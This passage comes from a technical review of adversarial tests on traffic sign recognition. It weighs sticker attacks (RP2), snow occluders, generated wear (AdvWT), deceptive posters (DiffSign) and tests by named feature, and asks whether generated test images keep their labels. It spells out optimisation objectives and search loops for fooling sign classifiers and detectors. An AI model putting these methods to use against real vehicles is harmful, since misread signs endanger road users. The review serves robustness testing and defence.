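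They also put printed strips on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances, the farthest being 4.6 m. The four networks gave 6 correct answers out of 16 with ordinary training and 12 with the new training. The improvement is encouraging, but the test used only four photographs of one sign, all taken from less than a fifth of the dry stopping distance in the simulated drive of Vassilev and colleagues. It therefore gives little evidence about whether the networks could read such a sign in time for a car to stop.

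### Robust Physical Perturbations as a test procedure

The patch test comes from Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Earlier searches usually changed one digital picture. A car films a sign from many positions, so a change that works in only one frame would hardly matter. RP2 therefore looks for a single change $\delta$ that works on average over many views:

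$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

$X^V$ contains views of the sign from different distances and angles, some photographed and some computed. $T_i$ fits the change to view $i$, and $J$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong class $y^*$ the tester has chosen, such as a 45 mph limit. The mask $M$ equals 1 where the search may alter the sign and 0 everywhere else, so the background does not change. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

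RP2 is stricter than the worst-case error above, which lets the search pick a new change for every picture. If $e(a,v)$ is 1 when change $a$ causes an error in view $v$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_v[e(a,v)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_v\big[\max_a e(a,v)\big]$$

The left side describes one sticker that stays on the sign during the whole approach, as it would for a real car. RP2 also designs the sticker to produce one particular wrong class, while the worst-case error counts any wrong class.

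To measure success, Eykholt and colleagues photographed the altered sign and an unaltered one from the same distances and angles. Let $c$ be a picture of the unaltered sign and $c'$ the matching picture of the altered one. The attack success rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}\{f(c') = y^* \text{ and } f(c) = y\}}{\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}\{f(c) = y\}}$$

The success rate excludes views in which the classifier would have failed even without the stickers. This is a good control, because the rate could otherwise include errors caused by distance or a steep angle.

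The laboratory test covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. LISA-CNN classified a stop sign with black and white stickers as a 45 mph limit in all 15. A second sticker design succeeded in 10 of them. For the road test, the team filmed the sign from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The first design succeeded in 84.8% of these frames, while LISA-CNN classified the unaltered sign correctly in every frame. A similar design, made for GTSRB-CNN, succeeded in 80% of the laboratory views and 87.5% of the frames.

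Voting over frames might not have helped. In the laboratory, LISA-CNN's confidence in the 45 mph limit was above 0.6 in 10 of the 15 views, including all the head-on views. Edge-TSR's voting step could lock a label at that level of confidence, although confidence is not directly comparable between networks.

It is much less certain how far these results extend to other classifiers. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one other layer, and scored 91% on ordinary test pictures. GTSRB-CNN scored 95.7%, below the average human volunteer on GTSRB, although its test set differed slightly because the team had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. The frames came from a few short drives past one intersection, so 84.8% can't be taken as the rate for stop signs in general.

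The team also cropped the signs by hand. When they later varied the crop at random, the average success rate fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. The networks still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so cropping mainly affected which wrong answer they gave.

### The reply that standard detectors were not fooled

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on the RP2 team's pictures and videos. Both detected every altered stop sign in the published pictures, and they detected those in the videos about as well as real stop signs. The researchers reported no detection rates because they thought the effect was too obvious to need statistics.

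Their explanation is that cutting a sign out exactly and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so RP2's success across many views may be less impressive than it looks. A detector draws its boxes less precisely, which shifts the sticker's position within the box, and it can use more of the picture. The random crops used by Eykholt and colleagues test part of this explanation and suggest that moving the crop does not restore the correct answer.

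The detectors also had an easier task. The stickers had been optimised against LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so the reply tested only whether the attack transferred to other models. The YOLO version was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the stop sign is the only labelled class of road sign, so it could not have output "45 mph". Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector, not that detectors are immune.

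Within months, the same group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), which describes patterns that do fool them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirms that the original RP2 changes were not enough, and reports that an extended version made a detector miss the stop sign altogether. The reply was right about those particular stickers, but its result is no longer evidence that detectors are safe.

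Lu and colleagues also argued that an attack on a sign classifier alone poses no particular threat, because no application needs to classify closely cropped signs. But some systems, such as Edge-TSR, have a separate classifier, and in these a sticker that doesn't affect the detector can still produce the wrong speed limit.

### Attacks beyond the usual baseline networks

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN remained the standard targets for years. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) asked how much the published success rates depend on these two networks. They trained eight networks on both datasets, using 16 classes of LISA and all 43 of GTSRB. LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN, which first learns to straighten the sign, were designed for traffic signs. ResNet18, MobileNetv2, DenseNet-121, ShuffleNetv2 and EfficientNet-B0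 are general-purpose networks of moderate size. Accuracy without attacks ranged from 99.3% to 99.9% on LISA and from 96.1% to 99.4% on GTSRB.

For each network, the researchers searched for changes to a stop sign and a 30 speed limit sign. An "inconspicuous" change had to look like grey dirt or graffiti, while a "visible" one could be more obvious. The digital results for the stop sign with networks trained on LISA show the pattern best. With the inconspicuous change, LISA-CNN classified the sign as "45 mph" with 95% confidence, CNN-STN with 89% and GTSRB-CNN with 80%. EfficientNet, DenseNet and ResNet18 made the same error with only 47%, 35% and 31% confidence. MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2 still classified the sign as "stop".

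Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the standard baselines are significantly more susceptible to attack than general-purpose networks, and that researchers should test new attacks on a wider range of networks. The first conclusion depends on the permitted set of changes. With the visible change, DenseNet's confidence in the wrong answer rose to 90% and ResNet18's to 89%, close to that of the older networks. Ordinary accuracy did not predict resistance. CNN-STN had the best accuracy on both datasets (tied with ResNet18 on LISA) but was easy to fool digitally, while ShuffleNetv2 had the worst accuracy and was one of the two most resistant networks.

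The researchers then printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the three sign-specific designs this way, not the other five. None of the networks mistook the original sign for the target class.

| Network design | Trained on | Success rate, inconspicuous | Success rate, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
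| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

Attack success against the LISA-CNN design fell from 100% to 1.7% when only the training data and the accompanying target class changed. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the weakness of the LISA-trained networks to the small dataset, which has 6,834 pictures in their version. A 100% success rate against LISA-CNN may therefore reflect a weak combination of network and data, and does not show that neural networks in general are this vulnerable.

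The success rate also depends on how well the search finds adversarial changes, so a low rate can mean a robust network, a weak search or a poor print. Eykholt and colleagues fooled GTSRB-CNN in 87.5% of frames, while Pavlitska and colleagues managed less than 5% with their own version of the method, though the network was trained on nearly the same data. The cause is also unclear for CNN-STN. The digital changes fooled it, but three of its four printed signs never did, and Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that those changes were too faint for the camera.

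This comparison is limited to two kinds of sign, and it does not show that larger networks are safe. The four networks of MohajerAnsari and colleagues misclassified between a third and more than half of the patched pictures, even though the search had targeted the old baselines.

### Snow, leaves and other natural occluders

Some recent tests alter signs only with things that could land on them naturally. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2025) used five American signs from Google Street View and nine pictures of snow patches made with image generators. A program tried each patch in many positions on each sign and kept the position that gave the most confident wrong answer. The classifier, LISA-CNN, had identified all five signs correctly without snow. With snow, the search found an error for 43 of the 45 combinations of sign and patch, and both exceptions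 were on the yield sign. Etim had earlier run a similar test with fallen leaves.

The network's confidence in its errors varied widely. It classified the snowy merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with more than 96% confidence for every patch, but one of its errors on the yield sign had a confidence of only 25.5%. A confidence threshold would have caught low-confidence errors like that one, but not the errors on the merge sign.

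The figure of 43 out of 45 is weak evidence about winter driving. The target was again LISA-CNN, the weakest of the usual baselines, and nobody put snow on a real sign. More importantly, the figure describes only the worst position for each patch. Etim does not report how often the network failed over all the positions tried, although the program classified a picture for each one and could have counted the errors with almost no extra work. That rate matters because failure at half of the positions would be a serious problem in any snowfall, while failure at one in ten thousand would matter mainly if somebody put the snow there on purpose.

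Even that share would weight all positions equally, whereas real snow collects on some parts of a sign more than others. By contrast, CURE-TSR adds computed snow without regard to the classifier, so it can give an average error rate for its own kind of snow but may miss a rare arrangement that causes a confident mistake.

Failures of this type also occur without any search for a damaging change. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another paper on fooling detectors, shows ordinary photographs of stop signs with graffiti, stickers or something covering them, which a standard detector gets wrong. The photographs are selected examples, so they do not give a failure rate either.

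### Are adversarial inputs out of distribution?

Amich and Eshete's results with pixel noise support the common view that adversarial inputs lie outside the distribution of ordinary pictures. Lu and colleagues offer a more general argument for it. The classifier scores well on its test set, which it would not do if ordinary photography often produced adversarial inputs, so these inputs must have a small total probability. This shows only that they are rare, and a rare picture can still come from the same distribution.

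In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) searched for adversarial examples without adding noise, because they accept that added noise takes a picture out of the distribution. They rendered half a million pictures of everyday objects, drawing the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges, so they knew the training distribution exactly. The search started from a correctly classified picture and moved the camera or the lights slightly within those ranges.

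Moving the camera caused a ResNet18 to make errors for 71% of the pictures, with an average change of 1.8% of the permitted range. Changing the lights caused errors for 42%, with an average change of 6.5%. Three transformer networks did worse, making errors for 85% or 86% of the pictures after camera changes.

The objects in these tests had no surface texture, and none were road signs. The networks were also not very accurate. The ResNet18 classified only 75% of random test pictures correctly, which makes it less surprising that an error was usually nearby. But in a simpler experiment in the same paper, networks that scored above 99% on an artificial task with two well-separated classes of points still had errors near every correctly classified test point, unless the training set was extremely large. Gilmer and colleagues cite another artificial dataset on which a search reliably found errors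 even though the network failed on fewer than one random example in 100 million.

Adversarial inputs can occur inside the distribution. Much of the dispute about this comes from using "out of distribution" in two senses. It can describe a single picture that the process behind the training data would almost never produce, such as a stop sign with finely tuned noise in every pixel. It can also describe a collection of pictures whose mixture differs from what that process would produce, even if every picture in it is ordinary. An adversarial search always produces a collection that is out of distribution in the second sense, because it keeps only the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Whether the individual pictures are also out of distribution depends on which changes the search is allowed to make. Pixel noise puts them out of distribution, but a slight change of camera angle does not.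 Stickers and snow fall somewhere in between, depending on which roads and seasons the training data covered.

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack in which someone submits unaltered test pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Against the GTSRB committee, this would take about 186 random pictures on average. They also point out that detecting adversarial inputs works best when the attacker's search method is fixed, because a detector can learn the distribution of inputs it produces. Once the attacker includes the detector in the search, that distribution is no longer fixed, and later attacks of this kind defeated many published detectors.

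### What one error proves

If a person can still read the altered sign, one confirmed error is enough to refute a manufacturer who claims that no sticker of that size can cause an error. What remains unknown is how often the road produces such a change. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that weather, wear or people produce the change $a$. For simplicity, suppose it is the same for every sign. The error rate in traffic is then

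$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} q(a)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x)) \neq y\}\Big]$$

In the example with 60 bad positions, this rate could be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on where stickers actually end up. The search gives no information about $q$, which would have to be estimated from photographs of real signs, or from vandalism records if the concern is deliberate attacks.

The share of positions that cause errors matters less for deliberate attacks. In a separate passage of *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that an error's importance for security depends on whether it is easy to find, repeatable and shared between many models. A sticker that fools a classifier on one busy road could affect every passing car that uses that classifier, even if such stickers are rare elsewhere.

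The best choice of classifier also depends on how often signs carry adversarial stickers, which is unknown. The rectangle training of Wu and colleagues lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.7% to about 95%. If it raises accuracy by 40 percentage points on signs with a worst-case sticker, it reduces total errors only when more than about 8% of signs carry one. Gilmer and colleagues show a similar calculation for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. Few roads can have that many adversarial stickers, although a missed stop sign may well deserve more weight than an ordinary mistake.

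## Tests with signs generated to cause errors

Tests with stickers and snow patches cover only the kinds of change that somebody thought to try. A generative model trained on photographs of damaged signs can combine rust, fading, dirt and scratches in ways that nobody specified. A search can then look through these generated images for adversarial ones, which the classifier gets wrong.

### Searching latent codes instead of pixels

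A colour crop of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and almost every way of setting them looks like static. A generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, usually much shorter, into a picture that resembles its training pictures. The tester starts from a code $z_0$ whose picture the classifier $f$ correctly assigns to class $y$, and looks for a nearby code $z$ with

$$f(G(z)) \neq y$$

Every candidate comes out of the generator, so it should look like a plausible sign.

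*SINVAD* (2020) is an early version of this idea. It compresses images into codes with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, and searches the codes instead of the pixels to keep the images plausible. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) searches the codes of StyleGAN, a GAN in which separate groups of numbers control coarse features, such as pose, and fine ones, such as texture. The search limits the size of changes to the codes but not to the pixels.

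A picture generated from a nearby code may no longer show class $y$. Many generators therefore also take the class, or a written prompt that names it, as input, as *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) explicitly requires that people still classify the picture correctly. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious and treats a changed answer as a signal rather than a definite error.

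Drawing codes at random can work better than searching for them. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) compared the two ways of collecting a thousand pictures that cause errors. The search needed far fewer candidates, but it took more computation overall because it had to measure the classifier's uncertainty for each one. It also produced fewer valid pictures, because favouring uncertainty made them less realistic. This result is for one search method and an older generator, but the problem is more general, since a classifier is often least certain about pictures that are also unclear to people.

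### How AdvWT learns damage

Irshad, Lee and colleagues applied latent-code search to traffic signs in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, first posted in March 2025. Their method, AdvWT, uses a generator trained on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, which they collected online and from public datasets. Each picture needed only the label "damaged" or "clean", not a type of damage.

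The generator is part of StarGAN-v2, a GAN that redraws a picture in a different style. A mapping network turns random numbers into a latent code $s$ that describes only the damage. The generator takes this code and a real picture $x$ of a clean sign, and draws the same sign with damage, $G(x, s)$. A third network, the style encoder $E$, computes such a code from a photograph.

Training combines seven penalties. One of them punishes the generator if two different damage codes lead to similar pictures, which encourages variety. Another, the cycle loss, is meant to protect the identity of the sign:

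$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x - G(G(x,s),\,E(x))\|_1\,\big]$$

The generator damages the sign and then redraws it in its original style, and the loss measures how much the redrawn sign differs from the original picture. Erasing the digits would make them hard to restore and so tend to raise the loss. However, a low loss shows only that the damaged sign kept enough information for a network to restore it, not necessarily that a person could still read it.

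Like the GAN of Sielemann and colleagues, AdvWT adds realistic wear to signs, but only AdvWT uses the classifier's outputs to choose the damage.

### One sign through the search

A hypothetical example, with made-up confidences, starts with a clean 80 km/h sign. The mapping network supplies a random damage code, and the generator draws the sign with faded paint and a few scratches. The classifier still labels it 80 km/h, with 96% confidence.

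In the first round, the search makes 30 new codes by randomly changing every number in the old code by up to 10%. The generator draws a sign from each code, and the classifier still labels all 30 signs as 80, but its confidence for one of them has fallen to 90%. The search keeps that sign's code and starts the second round from it, now with changes of up to 20%. By the fifth round, confidence is down to 55%. In the sixth, the classifier labels one of the 30 signs as 60, and the search stops and returns that sign.

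In general, each new number $s_i'$ comes from the range

$$s_i - \alpha|s_i| \;\le\; s_i' \;\le\; s_i + \alpha|s_i|$$

and the strength $\alpha$ grows from 0.1 to 1.5 over 15 rounds. The search gives up if none of its 450 candidates has changed the answer. It uses the classifier's confidences but not its weights, so a tester could run it on a supplier's closed product as long as the product reports confidences.

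A high success rate can occur even when the average error rate is low, as with the search over sticker positions. If a classifier failed on only 0.5% of damaged pictures, and the 450 candidates were independent random draws, at least one would cause an error about 90% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because AdvWT's candidates are neither independent nor equally strong.

The search also covers a wide range. At a strength of 1, a number in the code can drop to zero, and at higher strengths it can switch between positive and negative. Each round starts from the best code so far, so the changes accumulate. The loop doesn't check whether the later codes still produce damage like that in the training photographs.

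Stopping at the first changed answer also means that many of the returned pictures probably lie close to the border between two classes. Irshad and colleagues report one example with added fog in which the classifier's confidence dropped from 20% to 14% while its answer remained wrong. Edge-TSR's voting step would probably keep such a low-confidence error from reaching the dashboard.

### Error rates and transfer

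Irshad and colleagues tested eight networks, five convolutional and three transformers, on two small datasets, Hybrid and GTSRB-HQ. Hybrid has 2,199 training and 604 test pictures in 14 classes. GTSRB-HQ has 1,504 training and 309 test pictures in 10 classes, all high-quality pictures from GTSRB. They compared AdvWT with searches for the most damaging laser beam, shadow and patch of reflected light.

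The "direct" columns in the table give the average error when the search targets the same network that is tested. For the "transfer" columns, each network in turn was the target, and the other seven classified the resulting pictures. The range gives the lowest and highest average transfer among the targets.

| Change to the sign | Hybrid, direct | Hybrid, transfer | GTSRB-HQ, direct | GTSRB-HQ, transfer |
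|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | – | 3.8% | – |
| Laser | 70.0% | 23–38% | 59.7% | 12–27% |
| Shadow | 81.4% | 30–38% | 73.5% | 18–26% |
| Reflected light | 86.5% | 31–54% | 85.4% | 23–29% |
| AdvWT | 91.4% | 45–64% | 93.3% | 28–41% |

The paper gives the average error on clean Hybrid signs as 15.23%, but the eight figures in that row average about 9.6%. The success rates also appear to be shares of all the test pictures, including those that a network misclassified before any damage. For one transformer, which got 17.4% of the clean signs wrong, the success rate of 90.73% matches 548 of the 604 Hybrid pictures. Eykholt and colleagues excluded pictures that were misclassified before any damage, so their rates are not directly comparable with these.

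AdvWT had the highest average success rate on both datasets, although reflected light did slightly better against two of the eight networks on Hybrid. The ranking depends partly on the maximum strength chosen for each change. Irshad and colleagues set AdvWT's maximum so that it would succeed on about 98% of the test set. A stricter limit would have lowered its success rate, possibly below that of reflected light.

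For individual pairs of networks, AdvWT's transfer rate ranged from 20% to 72%, so the damage is evidently not specific to a single network. But some of this transfer may come from the wear itself rather than the search, since a badly worn sign is harder for any classifier to recognise. The natural control would be the first picture in each search, which has random damage from the generator and no optimisation. The paper's comparison of attacks does not include this control, so it is hard to say how much of the transfer the search adds.

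A classifier with ordinary training got 90.1% of photographs of real damaged signs right, an error rate of about 10%. The searches caused errors more than 90% of the time. The test pictures differ, so the two error rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the worst damage found in 450 attempts can cause far more errors than typical damage on the road. Training on AdvWT pictures raised the classifier's accuracy on the real damaged signs.

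The networks may also be unusually weak. They were trained on roughly 150 pictures per class, and their average accuracy of about 90% on clean Hybrid signs is far below the usual GTSRB results. Pavlitska and colleagues blamed a small training set for the weakness of LISA networks, and the same could apply here. Running AdvWT on a network trained on TS-1M would show whether more varied training data makes the search fail more often, but nobody has done this.

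In a physical test, Irshad and colleagues printed clean and damaged versions of a 50 km/h sign and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, at several distances and angles. The classifier misclassified damaged signs in the examples they show, so some of the errors persist after printing and photography. They give no success rate for this test, so the proportion that persists is unknown.

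### Do the damaged signs look real?

A stronger search succeeded more often but produced pictures less similar to the clean originals. Irshad and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. The AdvWT pictures averaged 0.78 on Hybrid and 0.75 on GTSRB-HQ. A low SSIM means that the change is large. Such a change can still be realistic, because a badly rusted sign looks unlike a new one, so people have to judge whether it is.

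Thirty-two people rated the realism of pictures from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17, AdvWT pictures 3.66, laser pictures 2.17 and shadow pictures 1.66. The study did not include reflected light, the method with the success rate closest to AdvWT's.

Irshad and colleagues conclude that AdvWT closely matches the perceived realism of real signs. It comes much closer than lasers and shadows, but their statistical test shows only that the four groups of pictures were not all rated the same. Because lasers and shadows looked so unrealistic, the test would have given a strong result even if people could easily tell AdvWT from real signs. The 32 people rated only ten sets of pictures, so the score depends on how typical those ten AdvWT pictures were. They rated how natural the pictures looked, which doesn't establish that they could still read the signs.

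The team also measured the distance between generated and real damage, using FID on CLIP features. For AdvWT, the distance was 25.5 to damaged signs from the team's own collection and 71.6 to an external set. Images from a simpler method that changes only colours were further from both sets, at 37.0 and 89.3. Because the distance to the external set was much larger for both methods, part of the increase must come from the set itself.

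All four of these distances lie below their own 95% confidence intervals. For AdvWT on its own collection, for example, the interval runs from 26.3 to 27.9. The likely cause is that FID is biased upwards in small samples. The intervals come from resampling, which repeats some pictures and omits others, so each resample contains fewer different pictures and its FID tends to be higher.

### Posters that a detector mistakes for signs

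AdvWT can only add wear to an existing sign, but a text-to-image diffusion model can draw almost anything described in a written prompt. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffSign, which uses such a model to design posters that a detector classifies as a stop sign or a speed limit sign, although people should see only graffiti or a picture of an animal.

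The correct answer to such a poster is "no sign", so DiffSign tests for false alarms. This is closer to OOD detection than to OOD generalisation, and its success rates should not be compared with AdvWT's.

The search adjusts two inputs of the diffusion model, the starting noise and the list of numbers that stands for an empty prompt. In each round, the model draws a picture. If the detector already finds the target sign in it, a program crops out that object, so that the search does not waste its effort on the background. The program then varies the picture's size and angle, pastes it into a street scene and runs the detector again. The search tries to lower the loss

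$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max(0,\ \tau - p_c)^2$$

$C$ contains the detector's boxes that best overlap the poster, $p_c$ is the confidence that box $c$ shows the target sign, and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. $L_d$ reaches zero once every box in $C$ passes the threshold. $L_s$ uses CLIP to measure how poorly the picture matches the disguise in the prompt, such as a painted ghost, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

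An experiment on computer-generated street scenes shows what each part contributes. The table gives the share of scenes in which the detector reported the target sign.

| Version of the search | Stop sign | Chinese speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from random noise | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| Starting from a picture of the target sign | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Without the detector term $L_d$ | 0.9% | 0.3% |
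| Without the disguise term $L_s$ | 88.6% | 81.7% |

The third row is a control of the kind that AdvWT lacks. Without guidance from the detector, the generator almost never drew a poster that caused a false alarm, so nearly all of the success comes from the search. Removing the disguise term barely changed the success rate, but the posters then often had the word "STOP" on them, because drawing something more like a stop sign is an easy way to trigger the detector.

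The first row shows how much the result depends on the generator. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model that Ma and colleagues used, could evidently draw stop signs well, but it contained little information about Chinese speed limit signs. When the search started from a picture of the sign, which supplied the missing information, the success rate against the same kind of detector rose from 14.6% to 82.5%. A tester who had stopped after the first experiment might have mistaken the low rate for evidence that the detector was fairly safe.

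The team also printed posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 m away, at various angles. The posters succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall. The success rate for the stop sign was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the rate for the 5 km/h limit stayed above 96% in all three conditions. The stop sign posters also worked on six other detectors that were not used in the search, with success rates between 64% and 100% on a sunny day.

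Of 121 people shown the pictures, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the target type, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. The disguise worked on most viewers, but in some cases a person would have made the same mistake as the detector. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, which is better than the 12% to 18% for most earlier methods but still suggests that they are conspicuous.

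Ma and colleagues ran a further experiment that is more useful for diagnosis. They removed one feature of the stop sign at a time from the prompt, searched again, and made three posters for each version. Without the word "STOP", people recognised the sign in only 19% of cases, but the detector still reported it in 82%. Without the octagonal shape, people recognised it in 35% of cases and the detector reported it in 62%. The detector seems to depend more on shape and colour than on the text. That would make sense for a detector trained on COCO, which never has to distinguish a stop sign from another class of road sign. However, three posters per version is a small sample, and a detector that has to distinguish a 60 speed limit sign from an 80 may behave differently.

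### Tests by named feature or written requirement

AdvWT produces a damaged sign that the classifier gets wrong, but it does not identify which part of the damage caused the error. Other test generators change one feature at a time to find the cause.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, do this with a tool called Detect. It changes a single number in a StyleGAN code, draws the new picture $x'$ and measures how much the classifier's score $F_t$ for the original class $t$ has moved. A model that handles both pictures and text then names the feature that changed. If the feature should not matter to the answer, but

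$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$, Detect reports it as spurious. If the feature should matter, Detect instead keeps changing it until the answer flips, to see where the classifier draws the line.

The worked example is a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. Changing the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes reversed its answer. For a speed limit sign, the shape of a digit should affect the answer, but rust on the pole should not. However, even the best of StyleGAN's codes separates features imperfectly, so changing one number may alter both the glasses and the eyebrows. On a sign, a number that mostly adds rust might also thin the strokes of a digit, and the tool could then attribute a change in the classifier's output to the wrong feature.

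*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) also generates test pictures, but starts from written rules of the form "if the picture shows A, the network shall do B". It selects the training pictures that show A, adapts a text-to-image model to them, generates a thousand new pictures and checks whether the network does B. A rule for signs might be "if the picture shows a 50 km/h sign partly covered by leaves, the classifier shall answer 50", but the paper's tests used handwritten digits, faces, animals and simulated driving scenes. Some of the driving rules concern traffic lights, but none requires the network to classify a sign.

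Across 19 rules, other classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated pictures met the stated condition. Pictures that do not meet it can make a test invalid. One rule required the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 m ahead in the same lane. The network failed about 11% of the tests of this rule. The researchers examined 30 of these failures and found a vehicle within 10 m in every picture, so the network had been right not to accelerate. The generator had apparently failed to learn the distance. After the researchers removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 m ahead from the generator's training data, only one test in a thousand failed, and that picture did not meet the condition either.

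The paper reports that such false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all tests for every rule. This measure makes the problem look smaller than it is for a developer, who has to investigate the failures. In the sample, all the failures for the green light rule were false alarms. Tests of a different rule, which required the car to slow down for a red or yellow light, failed very often. In the failures that the team inspected, the light was far down the road, so the problem was at least partly the wording of the rule.

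*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, August 2026) combines written rules with named features. A person first draws a tree of features that should not affect the rule. For example, the vehicle ahead branches into its colour, which branches into green or blue. An image editor changes one feature, with instructions to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. When the network breaks the rule, a second model compares the pictures before and after the edit and describes what changed, including features that are not in the tree. The next round tests these more closely.

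For the rule that a car must not accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead, painting that vehicle green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, and painting it blue caused failures in 11.3%. The comparison also identified teal, a colour that nobody had put in the tree. For a rule about not steering left out of the leftmost lane, changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing the traffic light poles in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed, and 93.4% of the pictures still met the rule's condition.

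SeFaR comes closest to both finding failures that nobody listed in advance and explaining them. It has been tested on driving scenes, traffic cones, pedestrians and rocks on Mars, but not yet on signs. A version for signs could find what AdvWT's misclassified pictures of damaged signs have in common, then add only that feature to new signs.

### Errors outside the generator's range

It is easy to see which corruptions are missing from a fixed list, such as the one for CURE-TSR, but harder to see what a generator leaves out, because that depends on what its training images showed and what it learned from them.

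Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that AdvWT does not bend signs or model how damaged surfaces reflect light. Even a search through every possible damage code would therefore miss an error caused by a bent sign. The researchers also warn that the generator may have overfitted to the damage in its fairly small collection of 2,272 pictures. If rust from road salt is rare in those pictures, it will probably be rare or poorly drawn in the tests too.

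Generators can also introduce faults. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) describes three in sign faces drawn by a diffusion model. Some training photographs had small extra text under the speed limit, and the model began to add meaningless text to signs that should have none. When the model drew a three-digit number on a sign seen at a steep angle, it squashed the digits and sometimes left one out. Shadows and dirt in the reference pictures gave whole signs the wrong colour.

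A missing digit is the most serious of these for a test. If the generator turns a 120 into a 20 and the classifier outputs 20, an automatic test that still uses 120 as the correct label will record an error even though the classification is correct. This is more likely with a search than with random sampling, because a search keeps images that change the classifier's output, and an image of a different sign reliably does so.

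## Whether a generated image is still a valid test

An error on a generated image counts against the classifier only if the image has a correct label and the tester knows it. The tester can't rely on the original image's label, because the generator may have changed the sign, for example by dropping a digit from a 120 speed limit.

### An 80 that wears into a 30

Suppose a generator starts from a clean 80 km/h sign and wears away the left side of the 8. With light wear, everybody still reads 80. With more wear, some people read 80, others read 30, and most are unsure. Once the left strokes are gone, the sign clearly shows 30. If the classifier outputs 30 at all three stages, a test that still uses the label 80 records three errors, but only the lightly worn sign shows a fault in the classifier. The half-worn sign has no clear answer, and the classifier is right about the fully worn one.

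Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's own list. The half-worn sign fails this condition. The fully worn sign meets it but lacks label preservation, which means that the altered picture still shows the class of the picture it was made from. If a search reports $N$ errors, a share $v$ of the pictures are valid, and a share $\ell$ of the valid ones keep their label, the number of genuine errors is

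$$N_{\text{genuine}} = N \cdot v \cdot \ell$$

With 100 reported errors, $v = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0.4$, only 32 are genuine.

An image's realism is separate from its validity. A 50 km/h sign painted pink and green looks unrealistic but is valid because anyone can read it, while a realistic photograph of rust may show no readable sign. AdvWT's realism ratings and FID therefore cannot establish that an image is valid or still has its original label.

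The tendency of searches to change the sign itself follows from what they minimise. The search in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* tries to lower

$$p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the expected class and the other term its highest confidence in any other class. A negative value counts as an error. For a good classifier, one of the surest ways to lower this number is to make the 8 look more like a 3.

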